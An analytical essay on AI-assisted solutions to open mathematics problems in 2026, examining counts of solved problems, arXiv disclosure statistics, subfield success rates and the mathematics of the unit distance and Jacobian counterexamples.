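The most famous of the resolved problems is the Riemann hypothesis of 1859. The Riemann zeta function extends the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … to complex numbers s, and the points where it equals zero determine how regularly the primes are spaced. Apart from some well-understood exceptions, these zeros lie in a strip where the real part of s is between 0 and 1. The hypothesis is that all the zeros in the strip lie on its centre line, where the real part is 1/2.

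Before October 2026, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in thin regions along the edges of the strip, which become ever narrower farther from the real axis. OpenAI's October manuscript proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, which excludes a quarter of the strip. The number theorist Frank Calegari called this a very strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the full hypothesis.

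The result limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8), or about 10¹⁴ for x = 10¹⁶. The Riemann hypothesis lowers this limit to roughly x^(1/2), or about 10⁸ for the same x. Anthropic's proof of the full hypothesis appeared on 20 November, about six weeks after the partial result.

VP ≠ VNP went from partial to full credit almost as quickly. It is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining a square grid of numbers. If the rows of a 2 × 2 grid are a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n grid, each is a sum of n! products. A well-known shortcut calculates the determinant in about n³ steps, but nobody has found one for the permanent. VP ≠ VNP means that the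 number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of n, so no such shortcut exists.

One of OpenAI's ten August results was that every formula for the permanent must have size at least about n⁴/log n. A manuscript in the October release proved a bound of about n³ on a related measure, the size of the determinant needed to express a permanent. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) recounts that Anthropic then released a proof of VP ≠ VNP itself on 23 November. OpenAI followed with another proof, and both companies also provided Lean versions. The two proofs count as one resolved problem, although they could count as a success for each company's system.

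Both problems would have counted as partial progress in October and as full solutions at the end of November, which is a reason to date any count that includes partial credit.

### Five older lists

In its August 2026 review *How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, looked for signs of faster progress on five older lists of open problems. It found three resolutions with AI: a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, problem 44 on the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100, and half of Green's problem 100. METR called this weak evidence that progress had sped up.

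The proofs that appeared in the autumn change that for the most famous lists. The last column of this table adds only the Navier–Stokes result and the Riemann hypothesis.

| List | Entries | Resolved by August 2026 | With AI | Added by the two autumn proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert's problems (1900), divided into parts | 28 | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Smale's problems (1998) | 18 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Millennium Prize Problems (2000) | 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
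| The Open Problems Project, on computational geometry | 78 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Green's problems (since 2018) | 101 | 15½ | 1½ | 0 |

The rows can't be added together because the Riemann hypothesis is on three of the lists. Smale's list also includes a question about the Navier–Stokes equations, but OpenAI's September proof doesn't answer it because Smale's version has no external force.

People had solved only one of the seven Millennium problems in the 25 years to the end of 2025. In 2026, AI systems solved two of the remaining six. That rate, one third, is very close to djbinder's 32%, but with only six problems the agreement may be luck.

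Green's list gives a better historical baseline because it has more problems and a steady record. People resolved 13 of its entries between 2019 and 2025, or just under two a year. By August 2026 there were three more full or partial resolutions, and METR doesn't attribute one of them to AI. At the old pace, we would expect one or two in eight months, and three or more would happen by chance about 13% of the time, so METR was right to be cautious about this list.

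By August, AI had solved none of the 78 problems in the Open Problems Project. People had solved 13 of them by 2010 and only four since. Many of the problems involve finding an algorithm or proving how difficult a task is, but people were already solving problems on the list so slowly that we can't tell from it whether AI is worse at such problems or whether anyone had tried it on them.

VP ≠ VNP isn't on any of the five lists as a separate problem, even though it was one of the main open problems in its field. A fixed list can prevent people from adding a problem after AI solves it, but it also leaves out important problems. Similar names can cause mistakes too. OpenAI's October result about solutions in fractions is known as Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers, but Hilbert's original problem was about whole-number solutions, and mathematicians settled it in 1970.

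METR's review also covers progress on matrix multiplication, which can be measured without counting solved problems. The standard method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps, and mathematicians have been trying to lower the exponent since 1969. It reached 2.3755 in 1990. Six improvements after 2010 lowered it only from 2.3737 to 2.3713, and in August METR saw no sign of acceleration. The October release includes a manuscript that lowers it to 2.25, a reduction about 50 times as large as those six combined. This earns partial credit because nobody knows how low the exponent can go, but a count of solved problems would leave it out.

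### Solved problems as a proxy for understanding

Many mathematicians object to these counts, even careful ones. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published an open letter titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* on 11 September 2026. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that the companies treat famous problems as a benchmark. They argued that solving a problem is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians really want.

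Solving a famous problem can stop being good evidence of new understanding once people aim directly at solving it. For most of the history of mathematics it was good evidence, because the solver had to develop new ideas and explain them to other mathematicians. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long. It establishes that the hypothesis is true, but nobody could learn why by reading it from beginning to end.

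An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had recently helped assemble went further and asked developers to stop testing proprietary models on advanced problems. OpenAI followed the group's advice on how to publish its October results but rejected this request, arguing that evaluating its internal models on mathematics helps it develop tools for scientists. If the laboratories stopped, the public would lose its main evidence of what unreleased models can do, and success rates would cover only models that outsiders can use.

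Gallagher (2026), head of the French Mathematical Society, puts part of the blame on mathematicians in *Slow Maths*. She complains that the profession was already rewarding technical prowess and numbers of publications, and had watched, "amused or even flattered", as a foundation offered cash prizes for a short list of problems. On this view, the laboratories have adopted a poor measure of success that mathematicians had been using for years. She also compares the use of AI to doping.

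The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, agrees that human understanding should stay at the centre of mathematics but doesn't think this justifies condemning the October release. The Association for Human Mathematics had complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson replied by imagining G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had requested proofs of his strange new identities. He expects that mathematicians who came to understand the ideas in all 372 results could use them to do many new things.

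Mathematicians who advised OpenAI took a similar view and called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). The company has promised to pay for workshops and conferences on the main results, but so far it has published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of them.

Some early evidence suggests that people can learn from AI proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of his in the solutions to two very different problems. The trick replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. He called the solutions "deeply creative". Mathematicians have also built on the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. By August, OpenAI had listed five follow-up papers, including one that disproves a well-known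 conjecture about sums and products for real numbers.

Follow-up work of this kind comes closer to what the Fields Medal winners want to measure, but it takes longer to appear than a solution. Counting later papers would also have problems, since AI can write those too. The objection is to treating the 6% or the 32 out of 100 as a measure of progress in mathematics, not to the accuracy of either number.

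## Comparing success across subfields

The claim that AI is better at combinatorics than at partial differential equations can mean that AI has solved more problems in combinatorics, that more combinatorics papers use AI, or that an attempt on an open problem is more likely to succeed in combinatorics. Only the third claim is about the success rate, and it has by far the least evidence.

The subfield with the most papers in which AI contributed to the mathematics may not have the highest share of such papers or the highest success rate per attempt. In the spring and summer of 2026, combinatorics had the most such papers, but metric geometry had a slightly higher share. Nobody had given one system comparable sets of open problems from both subfields, so we don't know in which one an attempt is more likely to succeed.

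### AI use in 32,944 arXiv submissions

The most detailed figures are for the share of papers that use AI. Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, collected all 32,944 papers posted on arXiv between 1 March and 20 August 2026 with mathematics as a main or secondary category. They had GPT-5.6 Terra fill in a questionnaire for each paper, supporting each answer about AI use with a quotation from the paper. The model only had to find and classify the authors' own statements, so it didn't need to follow the mathematics.

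A use counts as substantive if AI helped to construct a proof, formulate a problem, formalise or verify a result, or do the research in some similar way. Help with language, references or computer code doesn't count. Some use of AI was disclosed in 3,575 papers (10.9%), and substantive use in 1,712 (5.2%). Of the papers disclosing substantive use, 1,225 reported help with a proof.

The table shows 14 of the 31 subfields in the study, by each paper's main category.

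| Subfield | Papers | Substantive AI use | Share of papers | Share with AI help on a proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric geometry | 305 | 40 | 13.1% | 8.9% |
| Combinatorics | 3,382 | 397 | 11.7% | 9.0% |
| Number theory | 1,698 | 135 | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Classical analysis | 547 | 43 | 7.9% | 5.5% |
| Commutative algebra | 359 | 25 | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| Logic | 498 | 34 | 6.8% | 4.8% |
| Group theory | 657 | 43 | 6.5% | 5.3% |
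| Algebraic geometry | 1,462 | 95 | 6.5% | 4.6% |
| Probability | 1,712 | 110 | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| Geometric topology | 569 | 31 | 5.4% | 3.3% |
| Functional analysis | 988 | 52 | 5.3% | 4.0% |
| Differential geometry | 1,254 | 49 | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| Symplectic geometry | 167 | 4 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Analysis of PDEs | 3,035 | 67 | 2.2% | 1.5% |

(The study's own table labels commutative algebra "Algebraic Combinatorics" by mistake.)

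The evidence that metric geometry leads combinatorics is weak. Metric geometry has only 305 papers, so the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from about 10% to 17%, which includes the rate for combinatorics. If we count only papers in which AI helped with a proof, combinatorics is slightly ahead. The gap between either subfield and the analysis of PDEs is much too large to be due to chance.

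The definition of substantive use also matters more in some subfields than in others. In numerical analysis, 182 of 2,195 papers (8.3%) disclosed some use of AI, but only 42 (1.9%) disclosed substantive use. In combinatorics, well over half of the papers that disclosed AI use disclosed substantive use. Numerical analysts may be using AI mostly to write code, which can be essential to their research but doesn't count as substantive use.

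In small subfields, a few papers can change the rate a lot. K-theory, quantum algebra and symplectic geometry each had four substantive-use papers, which made up 7.7% of papers in K-theory but 1.9% in quantum algebra. The most prolific author in the study appeared on 20 substantive-use papers, half as many as there were in all of metric geometry.

These rates are also averages over a period when substantive use across all of mathematics rose from 1.4% of papers in March to 14.1% in the first 20 days of August. Jin and colleagues are still checking a sample of the model's answers by hand and haven't published an error rate. At least one figure in their paper must be wrong, because it gives an average length of 1.93 pages for papers that average more than 100,000 characters.

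### Papers that don't mention AI

A study of this kind misses any AI use that authors don't disclose. *The Disclosure Tax* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2026) argues that a mathematician gains almost nothing by disclosing AI help and risks a sceptical referee, or a reader who takes "AI-assisted" to mean "AI-generated". If everyone disclosed AI help, doing so would be as unremarkable as citing a software package, but until then each author has a reason to wait for others to go first.

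A later count by hand suggests that the arXiv study may have missed many AI contributions. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) read all 152 new papers in classical analysis and representation theory from one week in September, including those cross-listed from other categories. AI had contributed to the mathematics in 28 of the 76 papers in classical analysis (37%, compared with 7.9% in the arXiv study) and 25 of the 76 in representation theory (33%, compared with 5.6%).

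Growth explains part of the difference. If both subfields had followed the trend for mathematics as a whole, their August rates would have been about 21% and 15%, and De Bie's count came a month later. But 85 of the 152 papers he counted had no statement about AI, and only six stated that the authors hadn't used it. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 37% to 92% in classical analysis and from 33% to 89% in representation theory.

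A subfield could rank first just because its mathematicians are more open about using AI. Suppose that 30% of papers in each of two subfields use AI, and that authors disclose it in half of those papers in one subfield but only a tenth in the other. The measured rates would be 15% and 3%, a ratio of five to one, which is close to the ratio between combinatorics and the analysis of PDEs. I doubt that disclosure differs that much between subfields, but nobody has measured it.

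The growth in combinatorics papers also suggests that some AI use goes undisclosed. METR's review *How much has discovery accelerated?* reports that new combinatorics papers on arXiv rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, compared with an average of 368 a month in 2025. At the 2025 pace, about 2,100 combinatorics papers would have appeared during the period of the arXiv study. The actual number was nearly 1,300 higher, but only 687 papers disclosed any use of AI. Some of the extra papers may be unrelated to AI.

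### The 717 named problems

Jin and colleagues also listed the named open problems that the substantive-use papers addressed, in 717 records. The papers report that 510 of these problems (71%) were fully resolved, 329 by a proof and 181 by a disproof. Another 93 were partly resolved, 103 were still open, and 11 were unclear.

The 71% figure leaves out nearly all the failures, so it isn't a success rate. Mathematicians who try a chatbot on a famous conjecture and get nowhere don't usually write a paper about it. The arXiv data are compatible with a success rate of about 10%, if the 510 resolutions came from 5,000 attempts, or about 1%, if they came from 50,000.

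The numerator has problems too. A language model assigned the labels based on what authors wrote about their own results, and nobody checked the mathematics. The 717 records cover every paper with substantive AI use, even those where AI only formalised a known proof. For example, the oldest "resolved" problem in the study is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Ramanujan conjectured in 1913 and Nagell proved in 1948. The list also includes the Grothendieck vanishing theorem, which has been a standard result for decades. The papers on these two theorems presumably formalise known proofs in Lean.

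Some problems appear more than once. The sum-product conjecture of 1976 has two records among the 50 oldest resolved problems, apparently because two papers disproved it. One record is listed first under number theory and the other under combinatorics, so the conjecture adds to both subfields' totals. Conversely, three of the 50 come from one paper on a group of related Erdős problems.

Many of the problems are also fairly recent. Only 329 records include the year the problem was proposed, and 237 of those problems date from 2000 or later, including 36 from 2026.

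The records still show which subfields AI-assisted solutions come from. Combinatorics has by far the most records, followed by number theory, algebraic geometry and probability. Of the 50 oldest problems listed as resolved, 16 have combinatorics as their first category and 10 have number theory. These counts suggest where to expect the next AI-assisted solution, but not how likely any particular attempt is to succeed.

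### Grouping subfields

Grouping subfields under a broad label such as "geometry" hides most of the variation between them. Five arXiv categories are in or close to geometry: algebraic, differential, metric and symplectic geometry, and geometric topology. Together they had 219 substantive-use papers out of 3,757, or 5.8%. That is close to the 5.4% average for all 31 subfields, but the rates within the group range from 2.4% in symplectic geometry to 13.1% in metric geometry.

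The combined figure mostly reflects the two largest categories, algebraic and differential geometry, which account for 72% of the papers. Metric geometry accounts for only 8%, so its high rate barely affects the combined figure.

The choice of categories can also create or remove a difference between two groups. In this table, "analysis" combines analysis of PDEs, functional analysis, classical analysis, complex variables and spectral theory.

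| Group | Papers | Substantive AI use | Rate | Range within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry, five categories | 3,757 | 219 | 5.8% | 2.4–13.1% |
| Analysis, five categories | 5,222 | 191 | 3.7% | 2.2–7.9% |
| Analysis without PDEs | 2,187 | 124 | 5.7% | 3.5–7.9% |

Geometry seems to have a much higher success rate than analysis when analysis includes PDEs, but the two rates are level when PDEs are excluded. Classical analysis also has a higher rate than every geometry category except metric geometry. The same data could therefore be used to argue either that AI suits geometry better than analysis or that there is no difference.

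A subfield's success rate also depends on which problems the benchmark includes. The rate for "geometry" could go up just because a benchmark replaced some problems about symplectic manifolds with problems about packing discs.

### Equal success rates and a tenfold difference in solutions

In this invented example, an AI system has the same chance of solving a problem in subfield A as in subfield B, but people try it on ten times as many problems in A. Each solution becomes one paper, and no other papers use AI.

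| | Subfield A | Subfield B |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 2,000 | 200 |
| Problems solved | 100 | 10 |
| All papers in the subfield | 1,000 | 50 |
| Share of the 110 solutions | 91% | 9% |
| Share of papers that use AI | 10% | 20% |
| **Success rate** | **5%** | **5%** |

Neither the number of solutions nor the share of papers correctly measures how AI's ability at A compares with its ability at B. AI appears ten times better at A by the first measure and twice as good at B by the second.

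The number of attempts very probably differs this much between real subfields. In combinatorics, anyone can copy an Erdős problem from a public catalogue into a chatbot, but someone who wants to try an open problem in symplectic geometry may first have to find one and understand it.

### A success rate for geometric analysis

One recent experiment recorded every attempt within a single subfield, geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved spaces. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures, half relatively unknown and half moderately well known, that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. On 12 August 2026 the model gave its probability of success on each. It then worked on them until 1 September, with web access and several copies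 running in parallel.

Eight of the 100 problems turned out to have been solved before the forecasts, and five had unclear or faulty wording, so they were excluded. The model solved 9 of the remaining 87 (10.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.5% to 18.5%). Its forecasts implied that it would solve about 54. Without the exclusions, the result would have been 13 out of 100.

The nine successes came from only about six separate arguments, because one argument settled two linked problems and another settled three. Mathlib lacks much of the geometry involved, so some of the Lean proofs assume geometric facts instead of proving them. Those proofs would not yet earn credit under a strict rule like Adamczewski and Bloom's.

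In the neighbouring arXiv categories, only 3.9% of differential geometry papers and 2.2% of papers on the analysis of PDEs disclose substantive AI use. The model solved about one in ten of the problems it tried. Neither rate can be inferred from the other, because the first is a share of papers and the second is a share of attempted problems.

The 10% can't be compared directly with a rate from another subfield either. The model chose its own problems and avoided the most famous ones, so a random sample of open problems in geometric analysis would probably give a lower rate. The work also had no fixed budget, and Khaitan and colleagues describe the results as coming from an exploratory campaign.

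The forecasts were far too optimistic, but they helped separate easier problems from harder ones. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems (24%) to which it had given a probability of at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70 (7%). The size of this gap is uncertain because there were only nine successes. If it is roughly right, the choice of problems within one subfield can change the success rate by a factor of three, which is as large as many of the claimed differences between subfields.

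### How the mix of problems can reverse a ranking

AI can have a higher success rate on both easy and hard problems in one subfield than in another, yet a lower overall success rate there, if a larger share of that subfield's problems are hard.

| | Subfield C | Subfield D |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems solved | 32 of 80 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Hard problems solved | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
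| **All problems solved** | **33 of 100 (33%)** | **18 of 100 (18%)** |

The system solves a larger share of both the easy and the hard problems in subfield D than in subfield C, but its overall success rate is almost twice as high in C because most of the problems from C are easy. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

One remedy is to calculate what the rates would be if both subfields had the same mix of easy and hard problems. With equal numbers of each, the rate would be 22.5% in C and 30% in D, which correctly ranks D above C. This only works if the testers sort the problems by difficulty before any system tries them. If they call a problem easy because AI solved it, every subfield will have a 100% success rate on easy problems.

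This kind of difference probably explains much of the gap between physics and mathematics in Li and colleagues' benchmark, and it could also distort a comparison between any two subfields of mathematics.

### The table that a sound comparison needs

A sound comparison would have one row for each subfield and level of difficulty, and the following columns:

1. The number of problems attempted, from a list that the testers fixed in advance by the same rule in every subfield.
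2. The system, the date, the budget, the number of attempts and any human help, all identical from row to row.
3. The number of full solutions, with the same standard of checking throughout.
4. Separate counts of partial results, matched results, misstated problems and failures.
5. The success rate for full solutions, with a confidence interval.

Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark meets the first two requirements, but only for Erdős problems, so it can't supply most of the rows.

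The next table fills in the rows as far as two existing tests allow. The first row comes from Khaitan and colleagues' experiment with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. The other rows give GPT-6 Astra's results on Li and colleagues' problems, as graded by Qwen3.8-Max.

| Subfield or group | Problems attempted | Full solutions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric analysis | 87 | 9 | 5–19% |
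| Combinatorics | 12 | 0 | 0–26% |
| Geometry and topology | 8 | 1 | 0–53% |
| Algebraic geometry and commutative algebra | 7 | 0 | 0–41% |
| Analysis, PDEs and dynamics | 6 | 0 | 0–46% |
| Number theory | 5 | 0 | 0–52% |
| Representation theory and operator algebras | 4 | 0 | 0–60% |
| Optimisation and algorithms | 3 | 0 | 0–71% |
| Logic | 1 | 0 | 0–98% |
| Probability | None | – | – |

All the intervals overlap, so the table can't be used to rank the subfields. The first row also differs from the rest in the AI system, the conditions and how the problems were chosen. Metric geometry, the subfield with the highest share of AI-assisted papers, has no row of its own.

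Other tests fill few of the gaps in the table. First Proof has too few problems in each subfield, and the construction tests cover too few kinds of problem. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* covers only algebraic combinatorics, so it could add one row to the table but could not support a comparison between subfields. The difficulty columns are almost empty because, apart from the model's own forecasts in geometric analysis, neither test in the table sorted its problems by difficulty in advance.

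Filling the table well enough to compare subfields would take hundreds of problems from each. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 10% and 20%, a test needs about 200 problems per subfield. For rates of 5% and 10%, which are closer to what current systems achieve on open problems, it needs about 430. At $300 per attempt, 430 problems in each of 31 subfields would cost about $4 million. Small subfields might not have that many suitable problems. K-theory, for example, produced only 52 papers in the nearly six months of the arXiv study.

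OpenAI may already have enough data for a first comparison. Its October release drew on roughly 4,000 problems, an average of about 235 for each of the 17 fields. If OpenAI published how many problems it attempted in each field, anyone could calculate a success rate for each one. These rates would come from roughly the same system and procedure, but comparing them would still require allowing for differences in difficulty.

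## Why some subfields yield more solutions than others

Success rates for all 17 of OpenAI's fields would show where AI does best, but not why. At least seven factors could explain why so many of the early solutions were in combinatorics and number theory. Two of them, extra attempts and uneven disclosure, are unrelated to how good AI is at a subfield.

| Explanation | What we should find if it is the main reason |
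|---|---|
| Short, self-contained statements | Success falls as problems need more definitions, whatever the subfield |
| Answers that are easy to check | Success is high wherever a program can test an answer, including in algebra and analysis |
| Neglected problems that known methods can reach | Success is high on obscure problems and drops as the easy ones run out |
| Good coverage in Mathlib | Differences shrink when testers accept proofs in ordinary prose |
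| A literature that AI can recombine | Solutions use tools that specialists in the problem seldom know |
| More attempts and money | Solutions follow spending, and the rate per attempt is similar everywhere |
| Differences in disclosure | Differences shrink when somebody counts the AI use that authors left out |

### Why the Erdős problems fell early

According to Quanta Magazine, the main reason for the early solutions to Erdős problems is that most of the problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other subfields. This explanation is almost circular, because the Erdős problems are a large part of the evidence that models do better in those three subfields.

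Erdős's problems vary so much in difficulty that even a fairly weak AI system could solve some of them. Bloom had also gathered them from Erdős's 1,000 or more papers and chosen the most sensible version of each ambiguous one. The mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman says the laboratories realised that a single public list "could effectively be a benchmark".

When Bloom started the list, he hoped that techniques Erdős never knew would solve many of the "more obscure problems" and leave a core of difficult ones. This was already happening before AI made much difference, and between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site changed from open to solved, although some had older solutions. The early AI solutions continued this process and, Scientific American reported, often combined existing theorems. Bloom and Adamczewski suspect that even some famous problems need only a small change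 to a known method.

Neglect can't be the whole explanation, because AI has had little effect in at least one neglected subfield. Algebraic and arithmetic geometry has so few practitioners that Daniel Litt, who works in it, thinks a lack of attention arguably holds back every problem there. Yet he wrote in May 2026 that AI had so far had minimal impact on the area. He suspects that its well-known problems can seldom be solved by a clever argument without new theory. If he is right, a subfield yields many AI solutions only if it has neglected problems that existing methods can solve.

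### The disproof of the unit distance conjecture

The unit distance problem has received a lot of attention. Noga Alon, a combinatorialist at Princeton, believes that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry has thought about it. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) includes his comments and those of eight other mathematicians, along with a simplified version of the AI proof.

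The problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that this maximum grows only slightly faster than n. Under his conjecture, it stays below n^1.001 once n is large enough, and the same holds for any other exponent above 1.

His best example was a square grid of complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are integers. Two points are √m apart when their difference a + bi satisfies a² + b² = m. Some values of m allow many such differences. For example, 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², which gives 16 differences once we count signs and order. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √m turns all those distances into 1. The number of unit distances is then about n^(1 + c/log log n) for some constant c. The c/log log n term shrinks to zero as n grows, so the example fits the conjecture.

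The disproof generalises the grid:

1. It looks for many numbers of absolute value 1. Since 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), one such number is (2 + i)/(2 − i) = (3 + 4i)/5. Each prime that splits into a pair of factors like this offers a choice of which factor to put on top, so several pairs offer many combinations.
2. Erdős's grid in effect gets more combinations by using more primes. The new proof keeps the primes fixed and moves to ever larger number systems. If it takes 2f ordinary fractions to describe each number in the system, the single prime 101 can split into f pairs of factors. The number of combinations then grows exponentially with f.
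3. Some combinations don't correspond to actual numbers in the system. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich provides an infinite sequence of systems in which this loss is small enough for the gain to outweigh it.
4. Each number in the system has f complex coordinates, and the numbers from step 1 have absolute value 1 in all of them. The proof takes a large set of numbers whose coordinates are all below a fixed size. Adding a number from step 1 to a member of this set often gives another member.
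5. Keeping only one coordinate of each member gives a set of points in the plane. Two points that differ by a number from step 1 are exactly one unit apart.
6. There are at most C^f points, and an average point has at least c^f others at distance 1, where C and c are constants above 1. Since both quantities are exponential in f, the average number of neighbours is at least n^ε with ε = log c/log C, which doesn't shrink as n grows.

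The total is therefore at least about n^(1 + ε), which disproves the conjecture. In the simplified proof, ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014, according to *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026). The best known upper bound is still n^(4/3), so the true maximum remains unknown.

### Where the ideas came from

Most of the ideas already existed. Alon and colleagues trace the counting argument to Ellenberg and Venkatesh, and the sequence of number systems to Golod, Shafarevich and later authors. Other mathematicians had used similar sequences to build error-correcting codes and sphere packings. The new idea was to let the size of the number system grow in a problem about the plane.

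Sawin explains that this was hard to see because replacing the grid's number system with any other fixed one gives exactly Erdős's bound again, with no hint that a larger system would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to build a counterexample from systems of bounded size. He had also thought of using growing systems, but found them "a very scary dynamic" with too many choices to keep track of.

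Bloom says that to find the proof, a person would have needed a lot of time for the problem, a serious wish to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, faith that other number systems would help, and enough knowledge of class field theory, the branch of number theory that supplies step 3. Few people met all four conditions. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who commented on the proof could have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying it, but nobody had a reason to bring them together.

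These remarks support the explanation based on recombining the literature. They also suggest that a famous problem can have an approach that few people have tried. Most people had tried to prove the conjecture, but Arul Shankar reports that the model spent a large majority of its recorded reasoning trying to disprove it.

### The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, belongs to algebraic geometry. It concerns polynomial maps from n complex numbers to n complex numbers. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. If it is never zero, the map is locally invertible, so nearby points don't land in the same place. The conjecture is that the map is then invertible as a whole, so no two points land in the same place.

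Levent Alpöge's counterexample with Claude sends (x, y, z) to three polynomials:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). A computer algebra program can confirm this in seconds. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), a check in the proof assistant Isabelle, is dated 20 July, within about a day of the announcement.

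Finding the map is much harder than checking it. The polynomials have degree up to seven, so the determinant could have degree 18, and all 1,329 of its non-constant coefficients must be zero. (Terence Tao's explanation gives 1,299, apparently a slip.) Three general polynomials of degree seven have only 360 adjustable coefficients. Tao concludes that a brute-force search was very unlikely to succeed.

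In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Tao rebuilds the example from the multiplication of polynomials:

1. Multiply a linear polynomial ax + b by a quadratic cx² + dx + e. The result is a cubic, and a typical cubic arises in three ways. For example, (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) is x − 1 times a quadratic, but also x − 2 or x − 3 times a quadratic. Multiplication therefore isn't invertible.
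2. It can still be invertible locally. If the linear factor shares no root with the quadratic, a small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, so we can still tell which root belongs to the linear factor.
3. Doubling the linear factor and halving the quadratic leaves their product unchanged. The condition a²e − abd + b²c = 1 removes this freedom and also guarantees that the factors share no root.
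4. The five coefficients now have four degrees of freedom, but they don't form an ordinary four-dimensional space. Tao takes a three-dimensional slice by also requiring the x² coefficient of the cubic, ad + bc, to equal 1.
5. This slice turns out to be ordinary three-dimensional space in disguise. If a isn't zero, the two equations determine d and e from a, b and c. If a = 0, they become b²c = 1 and bc = 1, which force b = c = 1.
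6. The two cases fit together if we write b = 1 + at and c = 1 − (3/2)at + a²s. Then d and e are also polynomials in a, s and t, so these three numbers describe the whole slice.

The map from (a, s, t) to the other three coefficients of the cubic is essentially Alpöge's counterexample. Tao calls step 5 a miracle and has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

Other explanations followed quickly. *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026) credits the first geometric one to Andy Jiang, who posted it in a comment a day after the announcement, also with help from AI. David Speyer then described the map in terms of the tangent lines of a curve, according to *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026), which extends the construction to every dimension above two. The two-dimensional conjecture is still open.

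Arno van den Essen, who has studied the Jacobian Conjecture since 1985, wondered how anyone could have found the counterexample without AI. *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (van den Essen, 2026) shows how to find it using only very elementary mathematics, which suggests that people could have found it decades ago. Such judgements are unreliable in hindsight, though, and Tsimerman gave the same warning about the unit distance proof.

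The counterexamples to the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures have little in common, except that both conjectures were famous. The unit distance counterexample needs deep number theory and a long argument to justify it, while the Jacobian one fits in three lines. Easy checking may have helped with the Jacobian conjecture, but it doesn't explain the unit distance result.

### Testing the explanations

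A short statement doesn't guarantee success. GPT-6 Astra solved neither the Goldbach nor the Collatz conjecture on OpenProblemBench, though both are among the shortest in mathematics. Long statements may be less of an obstacle for a model than for a person. In the second attempt by Jenne and colleagues, the median input was only 6,309 tokens, including the definitions the conjecture needed and the entire first attempt. Even specialised conjectures from current papers can usually fit in a prompt this size.

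Easy checking isn't enough to produce more solutions either. MIPLIB is a public library of optimisation problems with whole-number variables, and a computer can quickly test whether a proposed solution is better than the best known one. *How much has discovery accelerated?* found no acceleration in MIPLIB's records by August 2026, and none of the records was credited to AI. METR called the lack of acceleration in optimisation somewhat of a puzzle. One possible explanation is that people had already spent years improving these solutions with powerful specialised software, leaving fewer easy gains.

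Mathlib affects which proofs a Lean benchmark can accept, but it had little to do with the most important early discoveries. For example, the model first wrote the unit distance proof in ordinary prose. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a Lean version that assumes two theorems from earlier work and is 14,831 lines long, about an eightieth of the length of the complete version.

Similarly, in the arXiv study by Jin and colleagues, AI helped with formalisation or verification in 99 of the 397 combinatorics papers with substantive AI use and 17 of the 67 on the analysis of PDEs, or 25% of each. If better Mathlib coverage were the main reason for combinatorics' lead, we would expect a higher share in combinatorics. This is only a rough test, because the category may include checks made without Lean.

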